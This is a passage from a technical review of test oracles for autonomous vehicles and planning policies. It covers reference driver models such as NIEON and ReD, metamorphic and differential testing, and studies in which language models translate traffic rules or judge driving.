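The reaction-time model did not brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. Its three crashes all involved vehicles that moved sideways quickly. People respond sooner when a situation is urgent, but this model waits 1.15 seconds whether the other vehicle swerves or drifts. The fuzzy model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and it once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Its developers had already tested it on recordings of ordinary German motorway traffic and found that it often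 reacted to vehicles that never left their lanes.

The sample contained only near-crashes, so the human drivers were bound to have a perfect record. This selection probably doesn't explain the result, because only 3 of the original 685 events (0.4%) were crashes, while the reaction-time model crashed in 3 of 38 (8%). The rates are not strictly comparable, because the 38 events were more dangerous than average, but the difference is large.

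It is harder to say how good these human drivers were. About two thirds were under 35, compared with a third of American licence holders. The original study mostly detected near-crashes from harsh braking or swerving, so it would have missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently, as well as those who never noticed it and were lucky. Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average drivers, or slightly worse, than to careful ones. If so, a model of a competent driver should brake earlier than these drivers did. That makes the reaction-time model look worse, and some of the fuzzy model's earlier braking may be what a careful driver would do. The study also covers only one of the regulation's three situations and ignores other traffic that might have caused a driver to brake.

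Errors in either direction matter for an oracle. In the worked example, a standard driver who started braking half a second earlier would need 4 metres less, so crashes would count as preventable down to 11.7 metres instead of 15.7. Under the slower model, a system could crash at 13 metres and still pass. An oversensitive model can fail a system unfairly. Suppose a vehicle drifts slightly, stays in its lane for a second or two and then suddenly cuts in. The fuzzy model may have slowed down because of the drift, and so avoid a crash that a competent person could not. A system that ignored the drift, as a person would, might fail the test.

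### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built NIEON, a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used it to judge the company's cars in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study that Waymo first released in 2022.

The NIEON model varies its response time with the situation. It starts from what a driver would expect, such as that an oncoming car will wait before turning. Analysts mark when the first evidence against this expectation appears and when the evidence is complete. A statistical model fitted to human driving data then predicts the response time from the interval between the two. NIEON can brake at up to 8.3 metres per second squared and can also swerve.

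The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and could use 72. They simulated Waymo's software in place of one driver at a time, giving 91 cases. In 52 of these, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash by not taking that action. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's unexpected action. It avoided 20 of these crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, and in three cases another vehicle hit its car from behind. The comparison with NIEON covers the remaining 16.

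Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. All six of NIEON's crashes involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them it had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded earlier.

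A difference of two crashes is small, and Waymo developed the software, the benchmark and the test. NIEON takes over from Waymo's software only once a conflict has begun, so it starts with the car's existing speed and position. The comparison therefore tests only the emergency response, and the oracle cannot fail a car for getting into the conflict. In one case NIEON had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the person in the real crash, who had been driving just below the speed limit, while NIEON started exactly at it.

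Waymo (2022) reports using the model, among many other methods, to help decide when to remove the human driver from its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco, and then to evaluate new software. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, which describes the company's test programme, uses the model to set an acceptance criterion.

### Modelling more of what drivers do

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how the person's beliefs change, which manoeuvre they choose and how they might avoid the conflict altogether. Analysts do not need to mark up each scenario, so Waymo could apply ReD to thousands of them.

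The research behind it appears in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025). The model of the driver repeatedly simulates how the situation could unfold, normally assuming that other people will follow the rules of the road. As events depart from the predicted and preferred outcomes, a measure of surprise accumulates, and when it passes a threshold the model makes a new plan. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

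The model also reproduced people's failures. In one version of another experiment, an oncoming car veered into the participant's lane at a shallow angle, straight towards them. Most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. In the turning scenario, a version without the assumption that other drivers would obey the rules avoided nearly every crash. The full model matches human behaviour better, but using it as the benchmark would treat more crashes as acceptable. ReD's settings may differ from the research model's, since Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver.

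Both UN models assume that one vehicle is following another, so they don't apply to a car joining a motorway. *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference driver for merging. Its decisions come from reinforcement learning, and safety constraints limit how it controls the car. In difficult merges, it drove more safely than the people it was compared with. That may make it a good benchmark, but it would take a separate argument to show that a driver built this way matches what society can expect of a competent person.

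All of these models represent a single driver. Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), notes that a reference model can instead represent a whole population, from cautious to aggressive drivers. Researchers can use such a model to estimate how many crashes and injuries a system would prevent, as well as whether it passes. The model by Schumann and colleagues does not yet represent a population. It uses the same settings in every run, and its reaction times vary less than those of real people.

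### How good is "competent"?

"Competent" could describe anyone from an average driver to an ideal one. According to Olleja, the numbers in the UN's reaction-time model appear to come from a small group of people in a Japanese driving simulator, with no direct evidence that they were competent or careful.

An average driver is a low standard if the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. At the other extreme, nobody drives like NIEON, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. Olleja warns that such a superhuman standard could delay systems that would already make the roads safer. Scanlon and colleagues argue that comparing systems with an ideal driver will lead to continued improvement. They also point out that many people in fatal crashes were impaired, so doing slightly better than them is a small achievement. But they cite research suggesting that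 society would benefit more from deploying a marginally better system soon than from waiting for a much better one.

These positions are easier to reconcile if developers and regulators use different models. There is little harm in a company aiming for an ideal driver. But if a regulator made that model the legal minimum, it would have to consider the people human drivers would injure while the system was kept off the road for falling short.

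One compromise is to collect data on real drivers and set the standard at, say, the 80th percentile. This works for a single measure, but combining several can make the standard too strict. If it required a driver to be in the best 20% for both reaction time and following distance, and the two were unrelated, only 4% of drivers would meet it. With three unrelated measures, fewer than 1% would.

### Where people are a poor guide

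The veering-car experiment shows that when people handle a situation so badly that the standard driver usually crashes, the oracle requires almost nothing of the machine, even if the machine could do better. The same applies to dangers that people cannot see. A car with sensors all round can monitor the road ahead, both sides and the rear at once, which no driver can do.

Some tasks have no human performance to copy. A person never has to keep driving after losing one of several radars, and no human operator personally flies a hundred drones in formation. The US defence guidebook's advice to hold autonomous systems to the standards of human operators would be little help for such tasks. Testers would need to start from the requirements instead.

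Reference driver models also cover little of what IDA calls good driving. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated testing concentrates on collision avoidance and neglects the rest of careful and competent driving.

### Should a machine have to drive like a person?

An oracle that checks only for crashes does not require human-like driving. Olleja and colleagues want benchmarks to cover timing too, and suggest that an automated car should generally brake neither later nor earlier than the reference driver. They are concerned that a car that brakes for no apparent reason will annoy its passengers and may endanger the people behind, who cannot predict it. But this requirement would considerably shrink the set of acceptable behaviours. A car would fail if it braked early because its radar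 had detected something a human driver could not see. A separate oracle that tests directly for unnecessary braking might be preferable.

The strongest reason to base the standard on a competent human may be that the alternatives handle risk badly. Olleja gives the example of a narrow street lined with parked cars, where a child could run out at any point. A car that had to rule out every collision would need to crawl. Competent people drive slowly there, but faster than a crawl. A model of their driving therefore includes a balance between safety and progress that engineers would otherwise have to choose. However, this balance may simply be a habit. People often do what is good enough at the time, and their accepting a risk does not show that they should.

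Waymo compares ReD to a crash-test dummy, which also stands in for a person so that testers can repeat the same test. The comparison is fair for repeatability, but a dummy is more useful when every manufacturer has to use the same one, and so far Waymo has mostly judged its own cars against its own driver models. The company says it is working with regulators and standards bodies towards a consensus on how to use such models. It has also released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can run the model on crashes that Waymo did not choose.

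## Can behaviour be judged by comparison when no standard has been written?

Testers judging a hundred drones flying in formation have no competent person to use as a model, and they may have no written rules either. They can still show that the drones flew badly by finding a better result to compare against, such as a plan found by a search program, the same system's performance in a harder situation, or that of another version. To do this, they need to know what the drones were trying to achieve, but not how the drones should have achieved it.

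### One better plan is enough

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in every state a system can be in. A neural network that steers a car is one example. Most earlier research tested policies by looking for situations that end in failure. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, object that some failures are unavoidable and so do not show a fault in the policy. They call a state a *bug* only if some other policy would do better from there.

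What counts as better depends on the tester's objective, such as reaching the goal at all or reaching it at the lowest cost. Suppose a delivery robot takes 12 moves to reach a hospital ward, and a search program finds a route that takes 9. The robot's policy is at fault, even if nobody knows whether the best route takes 9 moves or 6. Let $c_\pi(s)$ be the cost of the policy's plan from state $s$, $c(p)$ the cost of the plan $p$ that the search found, and $h^*(s)$ the unknown cost of the best plan. Then

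$$h^*(s) \le c(p) < c_\pi(s)$$

The robot therefore wasted at least 3 moves. If the search had found no route shorter than 12 moves, the policy could still have been at fault, because the search might have missed a better route.

Planning researchers have many methods for calculating a lower bound, which is a cost that no plan can beat. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that these bounds cannot confirm a bug by themselves, even when the tester compares two states. Suppose the robot takes 12 moves to reach the ward, and a lower bound shows that every route takes at least 7. The best route could still take anything from 7 to 12 moves, so the robot may have done nothing wrong. To confirm a bug, somebody has to find a better plan. A lower bound of exactly 12 could clear the policy, but on a hard problem the bound will often be too low for that.

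A policy can have a bug in this sense even if its next action is not wrong. For example, a robot in a corridor with an exit at each end might always turn around when it reaches one exit and head for the other. Each move could be part of a successful plan, but the robot never leaves. An oracle that judged the moves one at a time would pass them all, so Steinmetz and colleagues judge the whole run.

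They tested neural networks trained on ten standard planning problems. They used only instances that the network could solve from the intended starting point, then took short random walks to reach other states. In Blocksworld, where the task is rearranging stacks of blocks, the network failed from 8.5% of these states, although every one had a solution. When they steered the walks towards states where the network did badly, the failure rate rose to 64.4%. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the network reached the goal from every test state. But for about 90% of those states, a program for improving plans found a more efficient one, so an oracle that checked only for success would have missed the inefficiency.

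One oracle tries every sequence of up to two moves and then lets the policy take over again. If the policy now succeeds, its original failure was avoidable. This oracle caught 98% of the avoidable failures in Transport, where trucks deliver packages, but only 20% in VisitAll, where a robot has to visit every square of a grid. Every state in these two problems has a solution, so every failure is avoidable and these are true catch rates.

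In principle, these oracles raise no false alarms, because the better plan proves that the system could have done better. However, the plan has to work in reality as well as in the search program's model. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes a planner that checks whether a task was solvable. It tries out sequences of actions in the simulator and observes the effects, so it needs no separate model of the surroundings. It searches only to a limited depth, so it could miss a solution and wrongly excuse the system's failure.

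Comparison with a planner can also be unfair if the planner has more information than the system had. A planner with access to the simulator's full map can steer around a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but this does not show that the car should have done so. A fair comparison would give the planner only the information that the car could have had.

### Avoidable danger

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, apply the same idea to safety when an action can have several outcomes. They call a state safe if some policy is guaranteed to avoid danger from there. If the policy under test could reach danger from a safe state, they count that state as a bug.

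Suppose a car accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state on that drive counts as a bug, including the one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. This does little to help an engineer repair the policy. Jain and colleagues therefore define a *fault* as the decision that takes the system from a safe state to one where no policy can guarantee safety. Their software searches backwards along the path for this decision.

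The experiments covered puzzles, simulated trucks and control tasks such as balancing a pole. The best algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the test cases, and nearly always exactly one. It usually took a fraction of a second to tell whether a single state was safe. For small problems, this kind of search can also show that a policy was not at fault, by proving that no alternative would have guaranteed safety.

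Guaranteed safety is a strange standard for driving, though. On a street where a child could run out at any moment, a car might be able to guarantee safety by crawling or stopping, so driving at a normal speed would count as a bug. On a busy road where another vehicle could always swerve into the car, no policy can guarantee safety, so even reckless driving would not count as a bug. An oracle for such roads would need to compare the probability of a crash under different policies.

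### Failing the easier test

A *metamorphic relation* must hold between a system's behaviours in two related tests, even if nobody knows the correct behaviour in either. For example, cos(72) must equal cos(−72). A program that returned 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second would be wrong in at least one case. If it returned 0.5 for both, it would pass the test, although both answers are wrong.

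In driving, a tester might add an irrelevant object, such as a parked car behind a solid barrier, and check that the system does not brake for it. The tester might also change the weather. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier tests of driving software based on rules such as "speed down by 25% if rainy". Under this rule, a car that drove at 20 metres per second in the dry should drive at 15 in the rain. The rule would fail a car that slowed to 16, which might be safe, and pass one that drove through a town at 40 in the dry and 30 in the wet. Somebody also had to choose the 25%, as with the numbers in the formal traffic rules.

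Eniser and colleagues avoid such rules by comparing how two runs end. If a system copes with a situation but fails in a strictly easier one, the failure was avoidable. Suppose a car gets through heavy traffic without crashing. If the tester removes one of the vehicles ahead, the same manoeuvres would still work, so the tester can blame the car for a crash in the lighter traffic without knowing what the best manoeuvres were.

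The argument also works when outcomes are partly random. Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from state $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If $t$ is easier than $s$, then $P^*(t) \le P^*(s)$. If the policy fails more often from $t$ than from $s$, it follows that

$$P_\pi(t) > P_\pi(s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

so some other policy would do better from $t$.

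Eniser and colleagues tested this by training a car in a simple two-lane motorway game. They compared each test situation with up to 500 harder versions, each with one more vehicle at a safe distance ahead. The game was small enough for them to calculate a perfect oracle as well. On average, the metamorphic oracle reported 553 bugs and the perfect oracle 589, so the metamorphic oracle appears to have caught up to 94% of the bugs.

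The proof rules out false alarms only if the tester knows the exact probabilities, and the team estimated each one from 50 runs. Suppose that even the best possible driver would crash in 10% of runs from either of two situations. By chance, the car might crash 6 times in the easier one and 4 times in the harder one, and the oracle would report a bug. With up to 500 comparisons for each situation, such false alarms could be common wherever some risk is unavoidable. Eniser and colleagues leave proper statistical limits to future work.

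A faster version of the oracle gives both tests the same random events, so one run of each is enough. It found 71 bugs, compared with 80 for a perfect oracle of the same kind. A simpler rule, that the car should not change its decision when the situation gets easier, found only 40, because a car can make the same first move in both tests and go wrong later. That rule would also raise false alarms, because an extra gap in the traffic may be a good reason to change lanes. The team left these false alarms out of its count.

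When the random events are fixed, a sensible decision can turn out badly and be reported as a bug. The team checked for this in a moon-landing game and found that 98% of the reported bugs were also bugs on average over many runs. In the same game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so an oracle that treated every crash as a fault would have been wrong at least half the time.

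*Gimitest* (2026) repeats the method on Cart Pole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The tester starts the pole closer to vertical, which should make the task easier. This exposed more than 100 bugs, but the new task may not always be easier. If a leaning pole is already swinging back, starting it closer to vertical at the same speed could make it overshoot. Removing a slow lorry from real traffic could also make merging harder, because the cars behind it might speed up and leave less room. This can't happen in the motorway game, where the other vehicles never change speed or lane.

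The change also has to be small. If the tester removes nearly all the traffic, even a poor driver will probably cope, so the tester will learn nothing from the comparison.

### Finding the easier cases automatically

Eniser and colleagues designed their easier situations by hand, whereas *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) uses software to derive them from a formal description of the planning problem. The software calculates a number $D(s,t)$ such that the cost of the best plan from situation $t$ is at least $D(s,t)$ lower than the cost of the best plan from situation $s$.

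Suppose that $D(s,t) = 3$, meaning that $t$ needs at least 3 fewer moves than $s$, and the policy takes 12 moves from $s$ and 11 from $t$. Since 12 moves are enough from $s$, 9 must be enough from $t$, so the policy wasted at least 2 moves there. A check that only required the policy to do no worse from the easier state would have missed this. The comparison can also be useful when $t$ is harder than $s$, in which case $D(s,t)$ is negative. If $t$ needs at most 2 more moves than $s$, and the policy takes 10 moves from $s$ and 14 from $t$, then 12 would have been enough from $t$.

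In their most effective design, the software records the lowest known cost from every state it encounters and uses each new result to improve the others. The table gives the percentage of test states in which the software confirmed a bug by comparison alone, by search alone, and by both combined. The combined version also includes a short search of its own.

| Planning problem | Comparison | Search | Combined |
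|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 32.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 52.7 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 27.5 | 35.3 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 3.8 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Floortile | 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

Comparison nearly matched search on Satellite but found almost nothing on Storage, so a low bug count may reflect a weak oracle rather than a good policy. But comparison tended to find bugs sooner. On Transport, comparison with a short search added stayed ahead of the longer search in bugs found for more than half an hour.

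These problems have exact rules and fully known states. Deriving $D$ for a city street would be much harder, because nobody has a complete formal description of what pedestrians might do. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) extends the approach to embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body.

### Comparing a system with other versions

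In *differential testing*, the tester gives the same input to several systems and compares the results, as with Weyuker and Davis's pseudo-oracle for ordinary programs. Autonomous systems may differ only because there were two good options, so the tester also needs a measure of which result was better.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a final policy with others saved during its training. If any of them does better from a given state, the final policy has a bug in that state. The oracle can also switch between policies partway through a run, so a policy that never reaches the goal may still contribute a better stretch of the route. The method was competitive with the best existing oracles, and combining it with them worked better still.

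The results can also help developers choose which version of a policy to keep. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) scored saved versions partly by how many bugs an oracle found. For Miconic, a problem about operating lifts, the version with the best score had confirmed bugs in 47.5% of test states, compared with 66.7% for the version that solved the most validation problems. The best-scoring version reached its goal from every test state, so all its bugs were wasteful plans rather than failures. On six of the ten problems, the versions chosen by the two methods differed by less than one percentage point in their share of states with bugs.

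*Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents Delta, a tool that trains a rival policy, the "challenger", for the comparison. Delta first tests the original policy for safety failures, recording everything it does. It then trains the challenger only on those records and runs both policies from the same starting points. Delta reports an issue whenever the challenger earns a higher total reward.

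Two-hour runs on five simulated control tasks produced an average of 2,518 issues per task, but many were near-duplicates. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, Delta reported 3,752 issues from only 58 distinct regions of starting conditions. Any difference in reward counted as an issue, even reaching the top one step sooner. He and colleagues allow users to set a minimum difference, but they used zero in their experiments.

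A challenger that is worse overall can still prove a fault in the original policy whenever it does better on a particular task. On Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum, the challengers scored slightly worse than the original policy on average but still exposed 5,450 issues. This proof depends on the tasks being deterministic, as He and colleagues assume, because otherwise the challenger might have won by luck.

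### When systems share a mistake

The challenger's failure to do better does not validate the policy as near-optimal, although He and colleagues argue that it does. The challenger learns only from the policy's own records, and the most effective training method in the study keeps it close to the actions in those records. If the policy never tried a good shortcut, the challenger will probably not discover it either, so the two will agree and the oracle will report nothing.

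Versions from the same training run may share gaps, as may rival cars whose developers used similar data, so comparing them can miss those gaps. Metamorphic tests can also miss faults. A car that never detects cyclists might hit them in both heavy and light traffic, and so pass a test that only checks whether it does worse in light traffic. An independent planner is less likely to share the system's mistakes, but it may recommend the same bad route if both use the same faulty simulator.

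The results for Satellite suggest that the methods miss different bugs, so combining them should help. But even after a long series of tests with no reported bug, testers need a separate argument about how many bugs the oracles would have caught.

### Which parts of a normative oracle do these methods supply?

IDA's definition requires a standard, a method of comparison and a way of describing the result. The methods in this section have well-defined comparisons, and most can produce a number, but they leave much of the standard unwritten.

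| Method | What serves as the standard | Comparison | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A goal or cost, and a plan that does better | Two plans from the same state | At least 3 moves wasted |
| Metamorphic relation | A result that the system achieved in a related test | Two tests of one system | Difference in failure rates |
| Differential testing | A goal or reward, and another system's result | Two systems from the same state | Difference in reward |

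Each method still needs a definition of success or failure. This is easy to state for a crash, but for good driving somebody has to decide how much a minute's delay matters compared with a harsh stop, which is the same problem as ranking rules. Whether the method fully meets IDA's definition depends on where that decision came from. If testers derive the goal and these weights from users' requirements, a planner that searches for better behaviour can be part of a normative oracle.

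Delta instead uses the reward that the policy was trained to maximise. This can show that the policy falls short of its designers' objective, but not that the objective is wrong. Suppose the reward gives too little weight to the danger of soft ground. A policy that sensibly drives around a marsh could lose to a challenger that drives through it, and the oracle would report the detour as a bug. He and colleagues treat the design of the reward as a separate problem, but note that testers can add a new concern to the reward and rerun the comparison. Steinmetz and colleagues allow the testing objective to differ from the training objective from the start. For example, a tester could check only that a car avoids crashes, even if its developers also trained it to save time.

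The methods also differ in whether they can specify the preferred behaviour, as IDA would ideally like a normative model to do. A planner can supply a complete route, even if it is not the best one. A metamorphic relation can show that a car should have avoided a crash, but not how it should have driven.

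## Can language models write the oracle or act as one?

Writing thousands of checks by hand for each country's traffic code would be slow. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help in two ways. A model can translate a written rule into a check that ordinary software applies to every trace, or it can judge the trace itself. When a model translates rules, its mistakes occur before testing starts, in text that people can read and correct, whereas a model that judges traces can make a new mistake in every test.

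### From a driver's handbook to a simulated test

*TARGET* (Deng, Tu et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to turn rules from the Texas driver's handbook into simulated tests of driving software. GPT-4 filled in something like a form, with fields for the weather, the time, the road, its markings and signs, and the position and behaviour of each road user. Two more fields state what the car should do with its speed (such as "decelerate" or "yield") and its steering (such as "keep lane").

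For a rule that drivers should slow down in fog, GPT-4 first extracts the form's entries, "foggy" and "decelerate". A validation step checks them, and an alignment step fits them to the form's syntax. Ordinary software then searches the simulator's map for a suitable road, places the vehicles and sets the fog density to 0.5. During the test, the simulator logs positions, speeds and steering angles, and a function checks the log against the expected behaviour.

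The researchers wrote these functions themselves, one for each permitted entry. GPT-4 therefore chose the oracle from a predefined list, and a person still had to decide how much a car must slow down to count as decelerating.

To measure accuracy, the researchers filled in the form by hand for 98 rules and compared GPT-4's versions with their own. With extraction alone, GPT-4 got every field right for 71 rules. Validation raised this to 73 and alignment to 90. The older GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 got only about 30 right, so newer models would probably do better than GPT-4. However, the researchers had left out rules that came with a diagram, rules about parking, and rules for people other than drivers.

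After all three steps, GPT-4 filled in both expected-behaviour fields correctly for all 98 rules. The remaining errors were in the description of the situation, which can lead a test to check for the correct behaviour in the wrong situation. For example, GPT-4 sometimes failed to infer that a rule about changing lanes needs a road with several lanes. It also confused what a car was already doing with what it should do, and placed a junction in front of the car when the form required the car's position relative to the junction.

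Only 54 of the rules would run in the simulator, even after the researchers added missing signs and railway tracks. The simulator's map also labelled most broken lines as solid, so a check for crossing a solid line would raise false alarms even if GPT-4 had translated the rule correctly.

The published version of *TARGET* applied 284 scenarios to seven driving systems and reported 610 rule violations, collisions and timeouts. Developers confirmed two of the underlying problems. Because one fault can cause many failures, the other reports are not necessarily false alarms, but the total does not establish 610 separate faults.

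### Errors in translated rules

In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) had language models write the formulas themselves, in a temporal logic that can express durations. They designed the system to work with a human reviewer. Its accuracy with GPT-4 was about 73%, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review of the field.

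In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used harder material, 20 rules that German courts had derived from the law on solid white lines. They asked GPT-4.1 to translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The model must identify who must do what and under which conditions, describe the scene in ordinary language, write the code, and explain how the code matches the rule. The scene description is meant to supply facts that the law assumes without stating, such as that a solid line can separate traffic going in opposite directions.

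This method got 15 of the 20 rules right. A simpler prompt, with 19 worked examples and no intermediate steps, got 12 right. This method corrected four of the simpler prompt's mistakes and made one that the simpler prompt had avoided, so the test is too small to show how much the extra steps help. A third version, which started from rules that people had rewritten in more precise English, got only 11 right.

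The table lists problems that Zin and colleagues found across the three methods. The last column adds the effect each problem could have on an oracle.

| Problem | Example | Possible effect on the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| "And" instead of "or" | A rule covers lanes for going straight ahead or turning left | It ignores lanes that allow only one of these |
| Missing cause | Do not start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line | The verdict no longer depends on the lane's width |
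| Missing time | "Stop until the light turns green" becomes a permanent ban | A car that moves off on green fails |
| Vague term | "Safe distance" becomes a label with no number | It gives no verdict until somebody supplies the number |
| Missing priority | An emergency rule should override an ordinary one | A car that correctly makes way for an ambulance fails |

A better model might avoid most of these mistakes, but more accurate translation would not fix the vague terms. One of the 20 rules allows a driver to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". A faithful translation would leave "exceptional" undefined, so a tester still could not use it. If the model supplied a definition, it would be making new law instead of translating the rule.

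### Finding the rules that apply

An oracle also has to select the right rules for each situation. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and labelled each with tags such as "T-intersection", from a list of 227. Their software applies a provision only if the scene has all of its tags. If $K$ is the set of tags on the provision and $Q$ the set that describes the scene, the condition is

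$$K \subseteq Q$$

An extra tag can therefore stop a rule from applying where it should. When Jian and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, assign the tags without help, it found about 96% of the correct ones, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. It often added "intersection" to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights. With that tag, a provision would not apply to traffic lights at a pedestrian crossing between intersections, so a car that ran a red light there would pass the test.

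Jian and colleagues then trained a short sequence of numbers for each tag and fed it to the model with the question. The share of assigned tags that were correct rose to 76%, and the model still found 95% of the tags it should have assigned. The same model had done well on textbook-style questions from driving-licence exams, so a good exam result is poor evidence that a model can apply the law to a particular scene.

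The next step was to turn the selected provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lists' word overlap with human-written versions was 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 for the unaided model. This is a clear improvement, but word overlap is a weak measure of legal accuracy, since "stay 50 metres behind" and "stay 100 metres behind" differ by only one word.

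The team also built a monitor from the pipeline and used it on 20 autonomous vehicles in a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. According to the monitor, 85% of the vehicles crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly, for instance to emergency vehicles or pedestrians. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures do not show how often the vehicles would break the law on an ordinary drive. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is better evidence for the monitor than the overlap scores because the experts were checking verdicts on actual driving.

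### Can software catch a bad translation?

A program can easily detect some mistakes. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft formal descriptions of dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in. Each clause must name the road user whose movements it may change and those whose movements it may take into account. The car under test, for example, may not respond to the other car before the attack begins. A program checks the draft and returns any errors to the model for repair.

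The formula then serves to check whether a generated scenario is valid, not whether the car under test drives well. Zeng and colleagues also judged the scenarios independently of the formula, because a formula can follow every rule of the notation and still describe the wrong event. By that judgment, the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash situation types that their data could represent.

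Another approach is to refer uncertain translations to a person. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates written instructions into temporal logic and uses examples with known answers to decide which translations are too uncertain to accept without help. With target success rates of 95%, 97% and 99%, it achieved 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%, and referred fewer than 0.4% of cases to a person. However, the test instructions came from the same collection as the calibration examples, so the guaranteed success rate would not automatically carry over to the wording of a traffic code.

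A language model can also supply facts missing from a set of rules. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, consider a robot with two rules for low battery. One requires it to mute its notifications and the other requires it to send the user a warning. Software that checks rules for conflicts finds none, because it treats "mute notifications" and "send warning" as unrelated names. GPT-4 suggested that the two actions contradict each other, which lets the software find the conflict.

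A program then removes logical inconsistencies from the model's suggestions, and the people responsible for the rules review the rest. The human review matters because a false suggestion can still be consistent. For example, if a model suggested that a care robot's user could never be both undressed and distressed, the software would ignore every situation in which the user was both, and would miss any conflict over whether to open the curtains in those situations.

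### Letting the model judge the driving

Far fewer researchers seem to have used language models to judge driving systems than to generate test scenarios. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists only three studies of assessment and dozens of scenario generation.

The attraction of a judge is that it might recognise when a rule is too rigid. A widely used scoring method called EPDMS gives a car zero for lane keeping if it strays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds. A car that moves over 0.6 metres for three seconds to leave room for a stopped vehicle scores zero, while one that wanders a full metre for no reason but returns after 1.5 seconds gets full marks. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DriveCritic* that trained human drivers failed this test in about 13% of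 scenes in one collection.

Song and colleagues therefore trained a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to compare two paths for a car, one taken by a human driver and the other drawn from a stock set of alternatives. They focused on scenes where EPDMS seemed likely to misjudge the human driver. The trained model agreed with a human expert on 76% of the test pairs and did much better than EPDMS, although the choice of scenes put EPDMS at a disadvantage.

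The trained judge's 76% agreement with the expert doesn't show that it learned more than to recognise human driving, though it may have. The expert preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78%, so a program that could recognise human driving and always chose it would have scored higher than the judge without weighing safety against progress. The training may have encouraged the judge to do the same, because the researchers simply labelled the human path as better in more than half of the training pairs. GPT-5 labelled the rest.

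The expert, who was also the study's main author, labelled every test pair and discarded those that were too ambiguous. The labels therefore lack the range of opinion that Helou and colleagues got from their crowd. The labels also only pick a winner from each pair, so the test measures neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. A certifier would need recordings that people had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable.

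### A developer's own specification as the answer key

Some AI companies publish documents that describe how their chatbots should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used three of these documents to test 16 language models from six developers. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in the documents, and the models responded. Another model, the judge, was given the statement and examples of good and bad responses, and decided whether each new response complied. In IDA's terms, which *SpecEval* does not use, the document is the answer key and the judge is the grader.

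The main measure was how often a company's models complied with the company's own document, as judged by one of its models. Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Google's document was a set of rules from a 2022 research project, so the comparison between companies is rough. The figures also don't show how often the models broke the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad responses.

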